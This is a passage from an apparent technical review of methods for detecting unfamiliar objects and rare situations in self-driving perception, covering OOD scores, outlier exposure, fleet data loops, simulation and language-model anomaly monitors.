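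In a test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, Mahalanobis distance detected 54.5% of unfamiliar images, compared with 32.5% for maximum softmax. Making a small deliberate change to each input and combining distances from several layers raised this to 96.4%, a larger gain than the distance alone had achieved. The advantage was less reliable on street scenes. Zhao and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance gave slightly fewer false alarms than maximum softmax on images of road obstacles, but more on images with anomalies anywhere in the scene. One likely reason is that the formula treats each class as a single cluster of points, while "building" covers everything from glass towers to sheds. The calculation takes little compute, but the developer needs the training data to obtain the means and the covariance.

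Another idea is to train several networks on the same task and check whether they disagree. Such a group is called an ensemble. A version that saves memory, known as Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with different random parts switched off. The survey by Shoeb and colleagues gives the usual way to split the resulting uncertainty:

H[Y | x, D] = I[Y; θ | x, D] + E[ H[Y | x, θ] ]

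The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction Y for input x, given the training data D. The last term is the average entropy of the predictions from the individual networks, each with its own weights θ. It measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. The middle term measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training data and appears as disagreement between the networks.

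Suppose two networks each assign 50% to "car" and 50% to "person" for a blurred shape in the distance. The entropy of their average prediction is 0.69, all of it aleatoric. If one network instead assigns 100% to "car" and the other 100% to "person", the average and its entropy are the same, but the entropy is now all epistemic. Only the disagreement between the networks suggests an unfamiliar object, so total entropy is a poor OOD score wherever ordinary images are ambiguous.

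An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation. More seriously, networks trained on the same images can have the same gaps, and may all label the sofa "car". Shoeb and colleagues add that the two kinds of uncertainty are often strongly correlated in practice, which makes them hard to separate. On the road-obstacle benchmark in their survey, both the ensemble and dropout did worse than the maximum softmax of a single network.

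Density models ignore classes and estimate p(x), how common an input is in the training data, then flag inputs with a low value. One of the earliest methods for street scenes fitted a normalizing flow to the features of a segmentation network. A flow converts a complicated distribution into a simple one through reversible steps, which allows the density to be computed exactly. The flow is a second network to run, and it doesn't separate unknown objects from rare examples of known ones, so a fire engine may get a lower density than a sofa. Some density models also give images from a different dataset a higher likelihood than images from the one they were trained on. For these reasons, few recent methods rely on a single density.

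### Redrawing the scene from its labels

Resynthesis methods, popular from about 2019 to 2023, look for evidence that a segmentation network has mislabelled part of an image. The segmentation network first labels every pixel. A generative network, trained on ordinary street scenes, then draws a new image from the labels alone. If the sofa was labelled "road", the new image shows tarmac where the sofa was. A third network compares the two images and gives the mismatch a high OOD score.

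Comparing the original image with the redrawn one is difficult because labels do not specify colour, so a red car may be redrawn as blue and a dark street as bright. Subtracting one image from the other would flag both. Researchers therefore trained the third network to compare features that reflect what is in the image. SynBoost (2021) also gave this network each pixel's softmax entropy. JSR-Net (2021) redrew only the road surface, which saved computation, but Zhao and colleagues note that it still raised false alarms on thin structures. Its successor, DaCUP, added a step that tries to fill in each suspicious patch from its surroundings. If the filled-in patch matches the original, the system drops the alarm.

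A resynthesis system must label the image, redraw it from the labels and compare the two before it can give a warning, which makes real-time use difficult. It also performs poorly when the labels are noisy or fragmented, because the redrawn image is wrong in many places that contain no obstacle. According to Zhao and colleagues, interest in the approach has declined. Researchers have moved to methods that get an OOD score from a single network, often one trained with examples of things to flag.

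### Training on stand-in obstacles

Outlier exposure means training a model on stand-ins for unknown objects so that it learns to flag unknown objects it has not seen. For street scenes, researchers usually cut objects out of COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and paste them into Cityscapes images. They then train the network to label the original pixels correctly and to make uncertain predictions for the pasted ones.

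The training penalty that Liu and colleagues use for whole images shows how this works. It has two limits on the energy, m_in for familiar inputs and m_out for outliers:

penalty = max(0, E(familiar) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(outlier))²

With limits of −8 and −3, the car pixel in the earlier example, at −9.00, adds nothing to the loss. A sofa pixel at −4.07 adds 1.07², or about 1.1, so training changes the weights to raise its energy. The developer hopes that training on enough sofas, suitcases and zebras will give a bundle of pipes a high energy too.

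Outlier exposure made much more difference than the choice of score. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, energy missed 33% of unfamiliar images without outlier exposure and 3.3% with it. The softmax score with outlier exposure missed only 8.5%. Shoeb and colleagues saw a similar improvement on road obstacles when they added pasted COCO objects to the training of a modern segmentation network, which raised AUPRC from 43% to 82%.

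The extra training happens only once, and the finished network doesn't have to run any slower. But the network often gets worse at segmenting known classes, and in the same experiment its score on them dropped by about 2 percentage points. That loss may outweigh the benefit, because cars and pedestrians are far more common than fallen sofas. Residual Pattern Learning (RPL), a 2023 method, leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small module beside it. This protects accuracy on known classes, but the module may flag a region that the original network confidently labels "road", and the planner then needs a rule for which output to use.

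Critics object, more basically, that a network trained on outliers no longer faces true unknowns. Shoeb and colleagues question whether such samples are still out-of-distribution, and warn that the network may overfit to the objects it was shown. It may even learn to detect the pasting. Hendrycks and colleagues had criticised test images made by this method because pasted objects, unlike real obstacles, often have the wrong lighting and orientation. The choice of stand-ins can also limit what a method is designed to detect. *Towards Robust Autonomous Driving* (Asad, Ullah and colleagues, 2025) inserts random patches and unfamiliar objects into a top-down view of the scene, and its method targets only unknowns shaped like vehicles.

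The usual reply is that varied stand-ins teach a general notion of "object", often called objectness, and that a network does not need to have been trained on mattresses to separate a mattress from the road. Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024), in *UNCOVER*, put this to a test with an object detector. They added an "unknown" class and trained it on the many object types in LVIS, a dataset of everyday photographs with far more classes than driving datasets. They concede that this class will inevitably overfit to the types in the dataset. For that reason, they also trained the detector to predict how much of each box is covered by labelled objects of any class:

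target = area of the box covered by any labelled object / area of the box

If 4,000 of a box's 5,000 pixels lie on cars or people, its target is 0.8. This value is called an occupancy score and is unrelated to an occupancy grid. At run time, the detector keeps boxes with a high enough occupancy score even if their class scores are low. On a set of small objects lost on the road, the system found 59% of the unknown objects, compared with 49% using the detector's standard object score. It found only 16% of less typical unknowns in Cityscapes, such as wheelie bins and trailers, up from 13%. Many of these were small or partly hidden.

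These results partly support the reply. A notion of "object" seems to carry over to new kinds of compact things with clear outlines, such as boxes and lost cargo. But floodwater and an open trench are not objects in this sense, and a network is unlikely to learn to flag them from cut-outs of zebras and suitcases.

This approach can also be fast. UNCOVER processed about 26 images per second, while RPL and PEBAL, another method trained with outliers, managed about 3. UNCOVER can also use depth measurements to discard boxes that show no sign of anything standing up from the ground, such as those around shadows or road markings. This filter cut false alarms by an average of 18% across the detectors that Schmarje and colleagues tried, which suggests that measuring free space and scoring unfamiliarity work well together.

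### Mask2Former and the "rejected by all" rule

Scoring each pixel separately tends to produce speckled results, with half a sofa flagged and the other half labelled "road". Since 2023, many of the leading methods have avoided this by building on Mask2Former, a segmentation network from 2022 that predicts whole regions. It computes a fixed number of masks, commonly 100, and each mask i gives every pixel a value m_i between 0 and 1 for how strongly the pixel belongs to that region. The network also computes class probabilities p_i(k) for each mask, including one for "no object". A pixel's score for class k is the sum over all masks:

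q(k) = Σ_i p_i(k) × m_i

Unlike softmax shares, these scores do not have to add up to 1 over the known classes. A pixel can score low on all of them, which is the "none of these" that an ordinary closed-set network cannot express. The method RbA, short for "rejected by all", turns this into an OOD score:

RbA = −Σ_k tanh(q(k))

Because tanh levels off at 1, one very high class score cannot dominate the sum. Suppose a car pixel lies in one mask with m = 0.95 and a "car" probability of 0.98. Then q(car) is 0.93, and RbA is about −0.73 if the other scores are near zero. Now suppose a sofa pixel lies weakly in the road mask, giving q(road) = 0.05, and partly in a mask that is mostly "no object", giving q(car) = 0.12. Its RbA is about −0.17, which is closer to zero and marks the pixel as less familiar.

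RbA works without training on outliers, though outlier exposure improves it. UNO, a 2024 method, adds a separate class for pasted outliers. Its score is the probability of that class minus the highest probability of any known class, so a pixel can score high either because it resembles the pasted outliers or because it doesn't resemble any known class.

Such methods depend on the design of Mask2Former and usually do not transfer to other networks. Several use a version with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car. The network also learned to draw masks around known classes only, so it may not outline a new object well. And "no object" can mean that a mask matched nothing in the image, rather than that it matched something unknown.

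### Likelihood ratios and general-purpose features

A single density cannot tell an unusual patch of road from an obstacle, since both are rare in the training data. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues (2024), in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, therefore compare two densities:

LR = p_obstacle(x) / p_free(x)

Suppose a freshly patched strip of tarmac and a sofa both have a density of 0.001 under the free-road model. Under the obstacle model, the strip has a density of 0.00001 and the sofa 0.01. Dividing the obstacle density by the free-road density gives 0.01 for the strip and 10 for the sofa, so only the sofa counts as an obstacle. If both densities are correct, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test based on the same features misses fewer obstacles at the same rate of false alarms.

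The obstacle density is never fully correct, because nobody can collect every possible obstacle. Shoeb and colleagues argue that it does not have to be, because a new obstacle only needs to resemble the stand-ins more than it resembles free road. This is a more precise version of the argument from objectness, because it states what has to hold for the method to work. It also implies that the method could fail on an obstacle that looks like road, such as a grey plank on grey concrete.

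Their system flags a segment when the ratio is at least 1, regardless of how rare obstacles are. If one segment in 10,000 were an obstacle, accounting for that rarity would raise the threshold to about 10,000. They ignore rarity on purpose because they consider it safer to judge by the features alone.

The features come from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was trained on more than a billion masks to outline things in images without naming them. The system prompts SAM with a grid of points, gets a mask for each, and describes each segment with 2,048 numbers. It then compares each segment with 10,000 examples of free road and 10,000 of obstacles, all recorded by a test vehicle. The version that worked best replaces densities with the average similarity to the five nearest examples of each kind. A version with normalizing flows separated the training examples best but did worst on new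 images, a sign of overfitting.

The method produced cleaner outlines and fewer false detections than earlier ones. However, a small object can fall between the grid points and never get its own mask, so the system treats it as free road. On one of the two test sets, the method missed more than 5% of the obstacles this way. A finer grid would help but would take longer to process.

PixOOD, from the same year, trains without stand-in obstacles. It uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, and leaves its weights unchanged. For each known class, PixOOD maps the features of small image patches onto a two-dimensional plane and learns which parts of the plane that class normally occupies. It did well on obstacles on the road but raised many false alarms on whole street scenes. DINOv2's training images very probably include sofas, which may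 be why its features separate a sofa from tarmac. PixOOD's success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a system can flag things it has no experience of.

### Road layout and misplaced objects

A wheelie bin in the middle of the lane is a familiar object, so a network that reacts to unusual textures can miss it. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that outlier exposure makes this worse, because the pasted objects come from other datasets and so train the network to react to appearance. They built a training set, Logic-6K, by moving background objects already in Cityscapes onto the road. A moved object keeps the texture and lighting of an ordinary street scene, so its position is the main clue that it is an anomaly. Human reviewers removed images with floating objects or impossible perspective, which left over 6,000.

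LARAD keeps an existing segmentation network unchanged and adds a small branch to it. The branch first computes 1 minus the highest class score at each location, which applies the old maximum softmax idea to masks, and marks locations above 0.1 as suspicious. New trainable queries, the inputs from which the network computes its masks, can draw information only from the suspicious locations. Another component passes information between neighbouring patches so the branch can consider an object's surroundings.

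On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 photographs of animals, rocks, tyres and other things on roads, average precision rose from 92.1% to 94.1% when the researchers added Logic-6K to the training data. Removing the exchange between neighbouring patches lowered it to 92.3%. However, most of the objects in RoadAnomaly are unusual in themselves, so the test barely measures how well the method detects ordinary bins and cones in the wrong place, which was the aim of the work.

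The 0.1 cut-off also keeps a weakness of the older scores. If the original network gave the sofa a class score of 0.94, as in the three-class example, its location would score only 0.06 and the new queries could not use it. LARAD is weaker than PixOOD on very small objects, which Mu and colleagues attribute to its reliance on layout. In two of their failure cases, it flagged a carriage and some distant mountains because neither their texture nor their place in the scene had appeared in training.

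Speed is a clear advantage. Mu and colleagues collected the times below, but the graphics cards differ, so the comparison is rough. S2M turns another detector's OOD scores into boxes and passes them to SAM to get clean outlines.

| Method | Graphics card | Seconds per image | Distance travelled at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2M | A5000 | 0.28 | 8.3 m |
| RPL | A5000 | 0.22 | 6.5 m |
| RbA | A100 | 0.18 | 5.5 m |
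| LARAD | RTX 4090 | 0.07 | 2.2 m |

An RTX 4090 is a powerful desktop card, and the researchers have yet to adapt LARAD to the smaller computers that fit in vehicles.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) uses layout without further training. The method takes the road mask from a Mask2Former network. An unknown object usually leaves a hole in this mask. The software traces the outline of the road, fills it in to get a solid polygon, and subtracts the original mask, leaving only the holes.

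A hole may also contain an ordinary car or pedestrian. The software therefore cuts out the region in each hole and passes it to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP compares the region with descriptions of the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road", and optionally with general ones such as "an unexpected object on the road". If a known class scores above 0.8, the region receives an OOD score of 0.05, and otherwise it receives 0.99. Outside the flagged regions, the system keeps the scores from Maskomaly, an earlier method that also works without retraining.

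On 100 images of small objects lost on the road, average precision rose from 17% with Maskomaly to 67%, and to 75% with the general descriptions. On images with large and varied anomalies, average precision fell slightly, from 94% to 93%. This makes sense because the holes help most when an object is small and surrounded by road. A load that lies across the edge of the road leaves a notch in the outline instead of a hole, so the polygon may not include it. There is also no hole to find if the network labels the whole object "road".

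Using a network without retraining it also has a hidden drawback. Yan and Elger found by experiment that the network's 20th query produces the road mask, and Maskomaly relies on four other queries that happen to respond to anomalies. These query numbers are not set in advance, so a developer who retrains the network would have to find them again, and would need images of anomalies to identify the four.

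## Third view: train on more of the world

Supporters of the third view collect or manufacture examples of unfamiliar situations and train the network on them. A car that detects a mattress only as "something unfamiliar" can brake or ask for help. If its network had trained on many images of mattresses on roads, it could recognise the mattress and steer round it. The main difficulty is the long tail, meaning that there are so many kinds of rare situation that encountering one of them is not rare.

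In January 2026 Elon Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data, and that "reality has a super long tail of complexity" (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026). Tesla's cars passed that mileage within months, but Carscoops reported that an unsupervised version still did not seem close. On its *AI & Robotics* web page, Tesla calls advanced AI for vision and planning "the only way to achieve a general solution". Wayve, which sells driving software to carmakers, relies more on synthetic data. The investment firm Sequoia Capital, introducing an interview with Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes such data as central to his plan for handling new situations. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker Nvidia see a chance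 to improve driving "by simply scaling up training resources".

### The fleet data loop

Andrej Karpathy, then in charge of AI at Tesla, described a "data engine loop" in CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019). Engineers build a dataset, train a network on it, put the network in cars, add its mistakes to the dataset, and repeat the process.

At Waymo, a program called the Critic searches the logs of millions of miles a week for poor driving, such as braking late for a roll of carpet. Riders and local residents report more cases. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company then generates a better response to the same scene, such as braking earlier, and trains on it. Automatic labellers mark what is in the recordings. They can be larger and slower than the networks in the car because they don't have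 to run in real time. Waymo also trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their outputs fast enough for use on the road.

Before release, Waymo runs the new software through the scene in simulation, and the Critic checks whether the driving has improved. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists twelve acceptance criteria for major updates. According to Towards AI, Tesla's version of the loop adds each kind of failure to a permanent test set, so that engineers can notice if a later network repeats an old mistake. To find more cases like the one that failed, Tesla also runs new networks in "shadow mode", in which they process live camera images without controlling the car.

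The loop can correct only mistakes that a person or system detects. Waymo builds the Critic, the simulator and the driving software from the same underlying model. If that model represents a roll of carpet as a shadow, the car may run over it and the Critic may not flag the error. Passenger complaints and records of sudden braking or impacts can help reveal such errors because they do not depend on the model.

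### How a car selects what to upload

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in a talk that the company's fleet can supply 500 years of driving data every day, according to a summary by Merritt, who posts news about Tesla. Almost all of it is ordinary, so the cars need a rule for choosing which data to send.

A Tesla patent, Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, explains one such rule using a tyre lying in the road. Engineers first collect between 100 and 1,000 pictures of tyres on roads. They run these through the driving network already installed in the cars and record the numbers f that one of its middle layers computes. On those numbers they train a small classifier, which can be as simple as a weighted sum:

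score = w · f + b

The classifier adds only the weights w and the constant b. It can be this small because the driving network has already extracted shapes and textures from the image. Tesla can send it to cars over the air without changing the software that drives them, and the patent describes a cobblestone trigger that gathers images within minutes.

When the score passes a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.7, the car uploads the image. Other conditions, such as a limit of one upload every 30 minutes, prevent duplicates. People discard the pictures without tyres and label the rest for retraining. If several cars report an obstruction on one slip road, the server can request images from every passing car, even those with low scores. This brings in half-hidden tyres and odd angles that a classifier trained on a few hundred pictures would miss. The patent gives no measured results, and the method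 is limited because an engineer has to think of an obstacle, such as a tyre, before creating a trigger to find it.

Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo (2022) tried to remove that limit in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*. They fitted a normalizing flow to the features that an object detector computes for each object, and defined an object's rarity as −log p(x), where p(x) is the density of its features x. Supporters of the second view use similar densities to raise alarms on the road. When the score is used to choose objects for labelling, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of a labeller's time instead of causing an emergency stop, so the score can be much less accurate and still be useful.

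The researchers trained a detector on a tenth of a driving dataset with full human labels. From the rest, they sent about 3% of the objects to human labellers and labelled the others automatically. They used vehicles over 7 metres long to test performance on rare objects. These vehicles made up 2.6% of a random selection but 30.6% of the objects chosen by density. Average precision on them rose from 44% with automatic labels alone to 57% with the combined method. When humans labelled 6% of the objects, it matched that of a detector trained entirely on human labels.

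Choosing the objects that the detector got most wrong did not help, because many were distant or mostly hidden, and more examples do not reduce the aleatoric uncertainty this causes. The density method helped, but it scores only objects that the detector has already drawn a box around, so it cannot rank a mattress that the detector missed.

### A dataset of rare driving events

Outside researchers rarely have a fleet's driving logs to search, and most public driving data is uneventful. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides 4,021 recordings of rare events from Waymo's logs, each 20 seconds long, with images from eight cameras that together cover every direction.

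They selected events with rules written for categories such as construction, cut-ins and foreign object debris, which includes animals, large boxes and flooded roads. The rules used labels that Waymo's software had already attached to the logs. They used Google's Gemini model to search the database for unusual objects that the rules missed. In a trial on 6.39 million miles of driving, automatic selection kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total.

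Scoring a model on such events is awkward. A common measure is the distance between its planned path and the one the car really took, but a driver may reasonably pass a fallen scooter on either side. For each event, human raters instead scored three possible five-second paths out of 10. They took off 2 points for faults such as danger, illegality or slow reaction, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's path gets the full rating of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At speeds above 11 m/s, that means within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise after five seconds. Beyond this, the score is

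rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the error divided by the tolerance, in whichever direction is worse. A path 2.16 metres to the side of one rated 10 has d = 1.2 and scores 6.3. The final score never falls below 4, so hitting the scooter may cost no more than taking a harmless wrong turn.

Training on the rare events helped a little, raising a simple model's score on Waymo's internal test from 7.14 to 7.22. Using more cameras brought it to 7.30, and sampling several answers brought it to 7.39. Poutine, the best outside entry on the public test, reached 7.986. It is one of three entries built on the same family of vision-language models.

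| Model | Driving data | Reward in final training stage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | WOD-E2E and two other datasets | Closeness to the logged path | 7.556 |
| HMVLM | WOD-E2E only | None | 7.736 |
| Poutine | WOD-E2E and one other dataset | The raters' score | 7.986 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that extra data from other sources helps models of this type. The table supports this only weakly, since HMVLM used the least data and beat AutoVLA. Xu and colleagues attribute much of Poutine's lead over AutoVLA to Poutine's reward, which was the same score used in the test. The test is also open-loop, so the model plans a path but doesn't drive it, and the results don't show how it would respond after an early mistake.

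### Manufacturing floods and elephants

Simulation can supply that missing second. The simplest kind replays a recorded drive, with the other cars moving as they did on the day, whatever the simulated car does. In a closed-loop simulation, the other cars react to the simulated car, so if it brakes, the one behind brakes too. A network can then learn by trial and error.

Engineers can produce the camera images by rebuilding a recorded street in three dimensions and rendering it from new positions. This fails when the new route strays far from the recorded one, because the cameras never recorded what the car would pass. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a different kind of simulator, a world model that generates what the sensors would record next as the car moves. It is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was trained on a very large collection of videos. After further training, it can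 produce lidar measurements as well as images.

Engineers can use the model to edit a log, by changing noon to night, adding snow or placing another vehicle in the lane. They can rerun a recorded drive with the car going forward where it actually gave way. They can also create a scene by describing it in words. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because the scene comes from real footage, though the model still has to predict the lidar data.

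The announcement contains many clips but no measurements of realism. Waymo told Axios that its internal benchmarks show the highest realism yet (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, 2026). Waabi, another developer, runs paired tests of how its software drives in the real world and in simulation, and reports 99.7% agreement.

Paired testing is a sensible check, but it needs a real drive for every simulated one, and real drives are scarcest for the events most worth simulating. A simulator that scores well on ordinary streets may still simulate an elephant badly. Floods are easier to check, because a developer could flood a test track and compare the real lidar returns with the generated ones. Water reflects laser pulses in ways that a model trained mostly on dry roads could get wrong, and a network trained on that model's output would then learn to recognise floods unlike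 real ones. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Axios, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, objects most to using simulated data both to build such models and to validate them.

### End-to-end driving and what it hides

More data is of limited use if the software must then sort everything into a list of 19 classes. End-to-end networks, which turn sensor readings directly into a planned path, are attractive partly because they can avoid this limit. They can train on what human drivers did, so nobody has to name the object a driver steered round. Li (2024) says in a tutorial, *Wayve Tutorial CVPR2024 Hongyang*, that planning can still work when the perception part of such a network misses an object.

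Naumann and colleagues add that separate modules lose information at each handover and that their errors accumulate. In an end-to-end network, training adjusts every layer to reduce the error in the final path. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports Elluswamy's argument that these networks can also learn small judgments, such as whether to drive round a puddle, that would be hard to write as rules.

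Failures are harder to diagnose in a pure end-to-end network than in a system with separate modules. If a car with separate modules hits a fallen load, engineers can check whether the load was on its list of detected objects. If it was, they work on planning; otherwise, they work on perception. A pure end-to-end network produces no such list, so other software also has no list to check while the car is moving. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car has no way to "hit refresh" afterwards.

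Waymo itself compromises by training the whole system together while also having the model output objects and road layout in a readable form. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. In Merritt's summary, Tesla responds that engineers can prompt an end-to-end network for readable outputs too. Such outputs are useful for debugging, but they are limited evidence of how the network drives, because it may correctly report a tyre through one output while the part that steers makes no use of it.

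### Does training carry over to unseen cases?

Training data covers only what fleets drive past and what engineers think to simulate. Koopman says that even the best simulators cannot anticipate every random hazard, and Waymo agrees that finding every rare case is impossible. A category such as flooding can also be too broad to help. Waymo published its simulated flooded cul-de-sac in the same year that it filed its recall over flooded lanes.

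Holders of the third view reply that training does not have to cover every case, because a network with enough varied experience also behaves better in cases it has not met. Naumann and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They trained an end-to-end network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving and tested it in areas that were not in the training data. The error in its predicted position three seconds ahead kept falling as the data grew. With the largest error set to 1, their fitted curve is

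error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

At 8,192 hours this gives 0.58, already close to the 0.543 that would remain with unlimited data. Cutting the error by another 1% is estimated to take about 4,000 more hours, and cutting it by 5% about 273,000. A network with a larger image encoder reached the smaller network's final accuracy with about 3,000 hours, so part of that limit came from the network.

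The test areas were new, but the researchers deliberately kept the same mix of road types, light and weather as in training, so the result is more about new places than new kinds of hazard. In a simulator, on two quiet motorway routes, the networks stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, when they left the road roughly once per kilometre. The researchers attribute this partly to imitation, because human drivers seldom drift out of their lane and the recordings therefore contain few examples of getting back into it.

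In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result from Waymo, based on 447,000 hours of driving. As they used more computing power to train larger networks on more data, both prediction and closed-loop driving improved steadily. For a given amount of computing, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and they suggest that driving needs more examples to cover its less common situations. But their network receives the positions of road users and a map, not camera images, so the results don't show whether a car would detect the mattress.

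Adding variety to the training data may help more than adding volume. *Dash2Sim* (2026) turned dashcam videos of roadworks into simulations and trained a planner on a growing number of cities. Training on more cities cut the planner's failures to stay on drivable road by 16.2% compared with training on one. The 17 test cities were all in the largest training set, so some of the gain may come from having trained on those places. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) trained models to predict how traffic scenes develop and measured their "surprise" in Miami and Austin. Training on a mix of two sources gave 16.5% less surprise than training on the same amount of data from one. The mix also gave less surprise than the other source alone, even with three times as much data from that source. However, less surprise does not necessarily mean better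 driving, and a model with low surprise in every scene would be poor at detecting hazards.

A more direct test would be to remove every flooded road from the training data and check whether training on more of everything else improves driving in floods. Jiang and colleagues ran a loosely similar test with vehicle sizes. Adding labels only for vehicles over 7 metres long improved detection of those vehicles but not of ordinary ones. However, the detector was already good at detecting ordinary vehicles, so it had little room to improve.

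## Fourth view: let a general-purpose model interpret the scene

More training data helps least when the objects in a scene are all familiar but their arrangement is unusual. When a Tesla encountered a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, its display showed a stream of lights passing through the car. Other Teslas have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) point out that the perception software was arguably right each time, since these were traffic lights and stop signs. They call such a scene a semantic anomaly, meaning an unusual combination of things that are each in-distribution, whereas a semantic shift involves an unknown object.

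Lidar would have placed the truck correctly, and an OOD score for the lights would probably have been low because they looked like traffic lights. There are too many possible arrangements to collect examples of each. Two hundred kinds of object and ten kinds of place make 2,000 pairs of object and place, and a scene that combines two of those pairs can be made in about two million ways.

People know that trucks carry things and that a traffic light on a truck doesn't control a junction. Supporters of the fourth view want to get this common sense from language models and vision-language models, which have learned about far more than driving from text and images. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists common-sense knowledge among the things a vehicle must apply in long-tail situations. Nvidia makes the same case for situations that are "difficult to anticipate and train for",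 though it sells the hardware that runs such models.

### Describing the scene in words

Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor that checks the camera image twice a second. A detector lists the objects in the image with some context, such as "traffic light on a truck". The monitor then gives this list to a language model and prompts it to reason step by step about whether anything in the scene could make the car behave unsafely. A vision-language model can take the image directly, without the list.

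The detector, OWL-ViT, is open-vocabulary, meaning it takes its list of classes as text at run time. It turns each phrase and each image region into a vector, and it is trained so that the vectors of matching phrases and regions point in similar directions. A region gets the label of the best-matching phrase if the match is strong enough. An engineer can therefore add the class "sofa" by typing the word, without retraining the model.

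The detector still finds only what is on the list. Suppose the list contains "car", "truck" and "motorcycle", and the threshold for a match is 0.3. A mobility scooter might match "motorcycle" at 0.45, so the detector labels it a motorcycle and the prediction module predicts that it will move much faster than it can. A bundle of pipes might match nothing above 0.12, so the detector draws no box. Much like a closed-set detector, it mislabels unknown objects that resemble a listed class and misses the rest. Adding a vague phrase such as "object on the road" to the list catches more unknown objects, but may also match shadows and road markings.

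Elhafsi and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 anomalies in CARLA, a driving simulator. The anomalies included stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and an elephant or aeroplane in the next lane. The misleading signs and lights made the simulated car stop in dangerous places, such as the middle of a junction. They compared the monitor with Mahalanobis distance and SCOD, a method that estimates how uncertain the car's object detector is.

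| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms on normal observations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with OWL-ViT | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with a perfect object list | 100% | 8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |

The scoring was generous, because a single alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view counted as a catch. With a false-alarm rate of 22%, five independent observations would produce at least one alarm by chance 71% of the time. But Mahalanobis distance had nearly the same false-alarm rate and caught only half as many anomalies, so chance alarms don't explain the language model's lead.

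False alarms are a serious problem. At ordinary traffic lights, the monitor raised a false alarm on 46% of observations. Even with perfect object lists, the rate was 8%, which at two checks per second would mean a false alarm about every six seconds, although these test scenes were unusually full of signs and lights. OWL-ViT often reported billboards that did not exist. In one case it described a real stop sign as an image on a billboard, an error that might lead a car relying on the description to drive through the junction.

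The language model also flagged only 9% of the mistakes that the car's own detector made in the object list, while SCOD flagged 80% at a similar false-alarm rate. Elhafsi and colleagues therefore see the two methods as complementary.

What confuses a particular robot can also differ from what would confuse a person. In a second experiment, a robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls. The language model flagged 86% of the scenes that contained a misleading extra object, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks. But the arm failed about 30% of the time even without an extra object, often by reaching for empty space, and the model's common-sense reasoning did not predict those failures.

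### A fast alarm and a slower answer

A car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 15 metres for every second a model takes to answer. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) measured average response times of 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds for GPT-4 when each reasoned step by step over a network connection. The car would travel about 47 and 283 metres in those times. Later models can be much faster, but the researchers found a way to use slow ones by handling the alarm separately from the decision about how to respond.

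The alarm comes from an embedding model, which turns a description into a vector so that descriptions with similar meanings point in similar directions. The robot stores the vectors e₁, e₂ and so on from its past normal operation. For a new observation with vector e, the simplest score is

s = −max over i of cos(e, eᵢ)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose the closest match to "a keyboard on the ground" has a cosine of 0.82. The score is −0.82. If 95% of normal observations score −0.90 or lower, the keyboard raises the alarm. Computing the vector took 0.03 seconds with a small model on a drone's computer.

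After an alarm, a generative language model selects whether the robot should carry on or use one of several fallbacks that engineers have defined, such as landing in a field. Until the model's output arrives, the planner only makes moves that keep the available fallbacks within reach. It computes a path to each one and forces all the paths to begin with the same controls, for as long as the model may take to respond. In practice, this usually slows the robot down.

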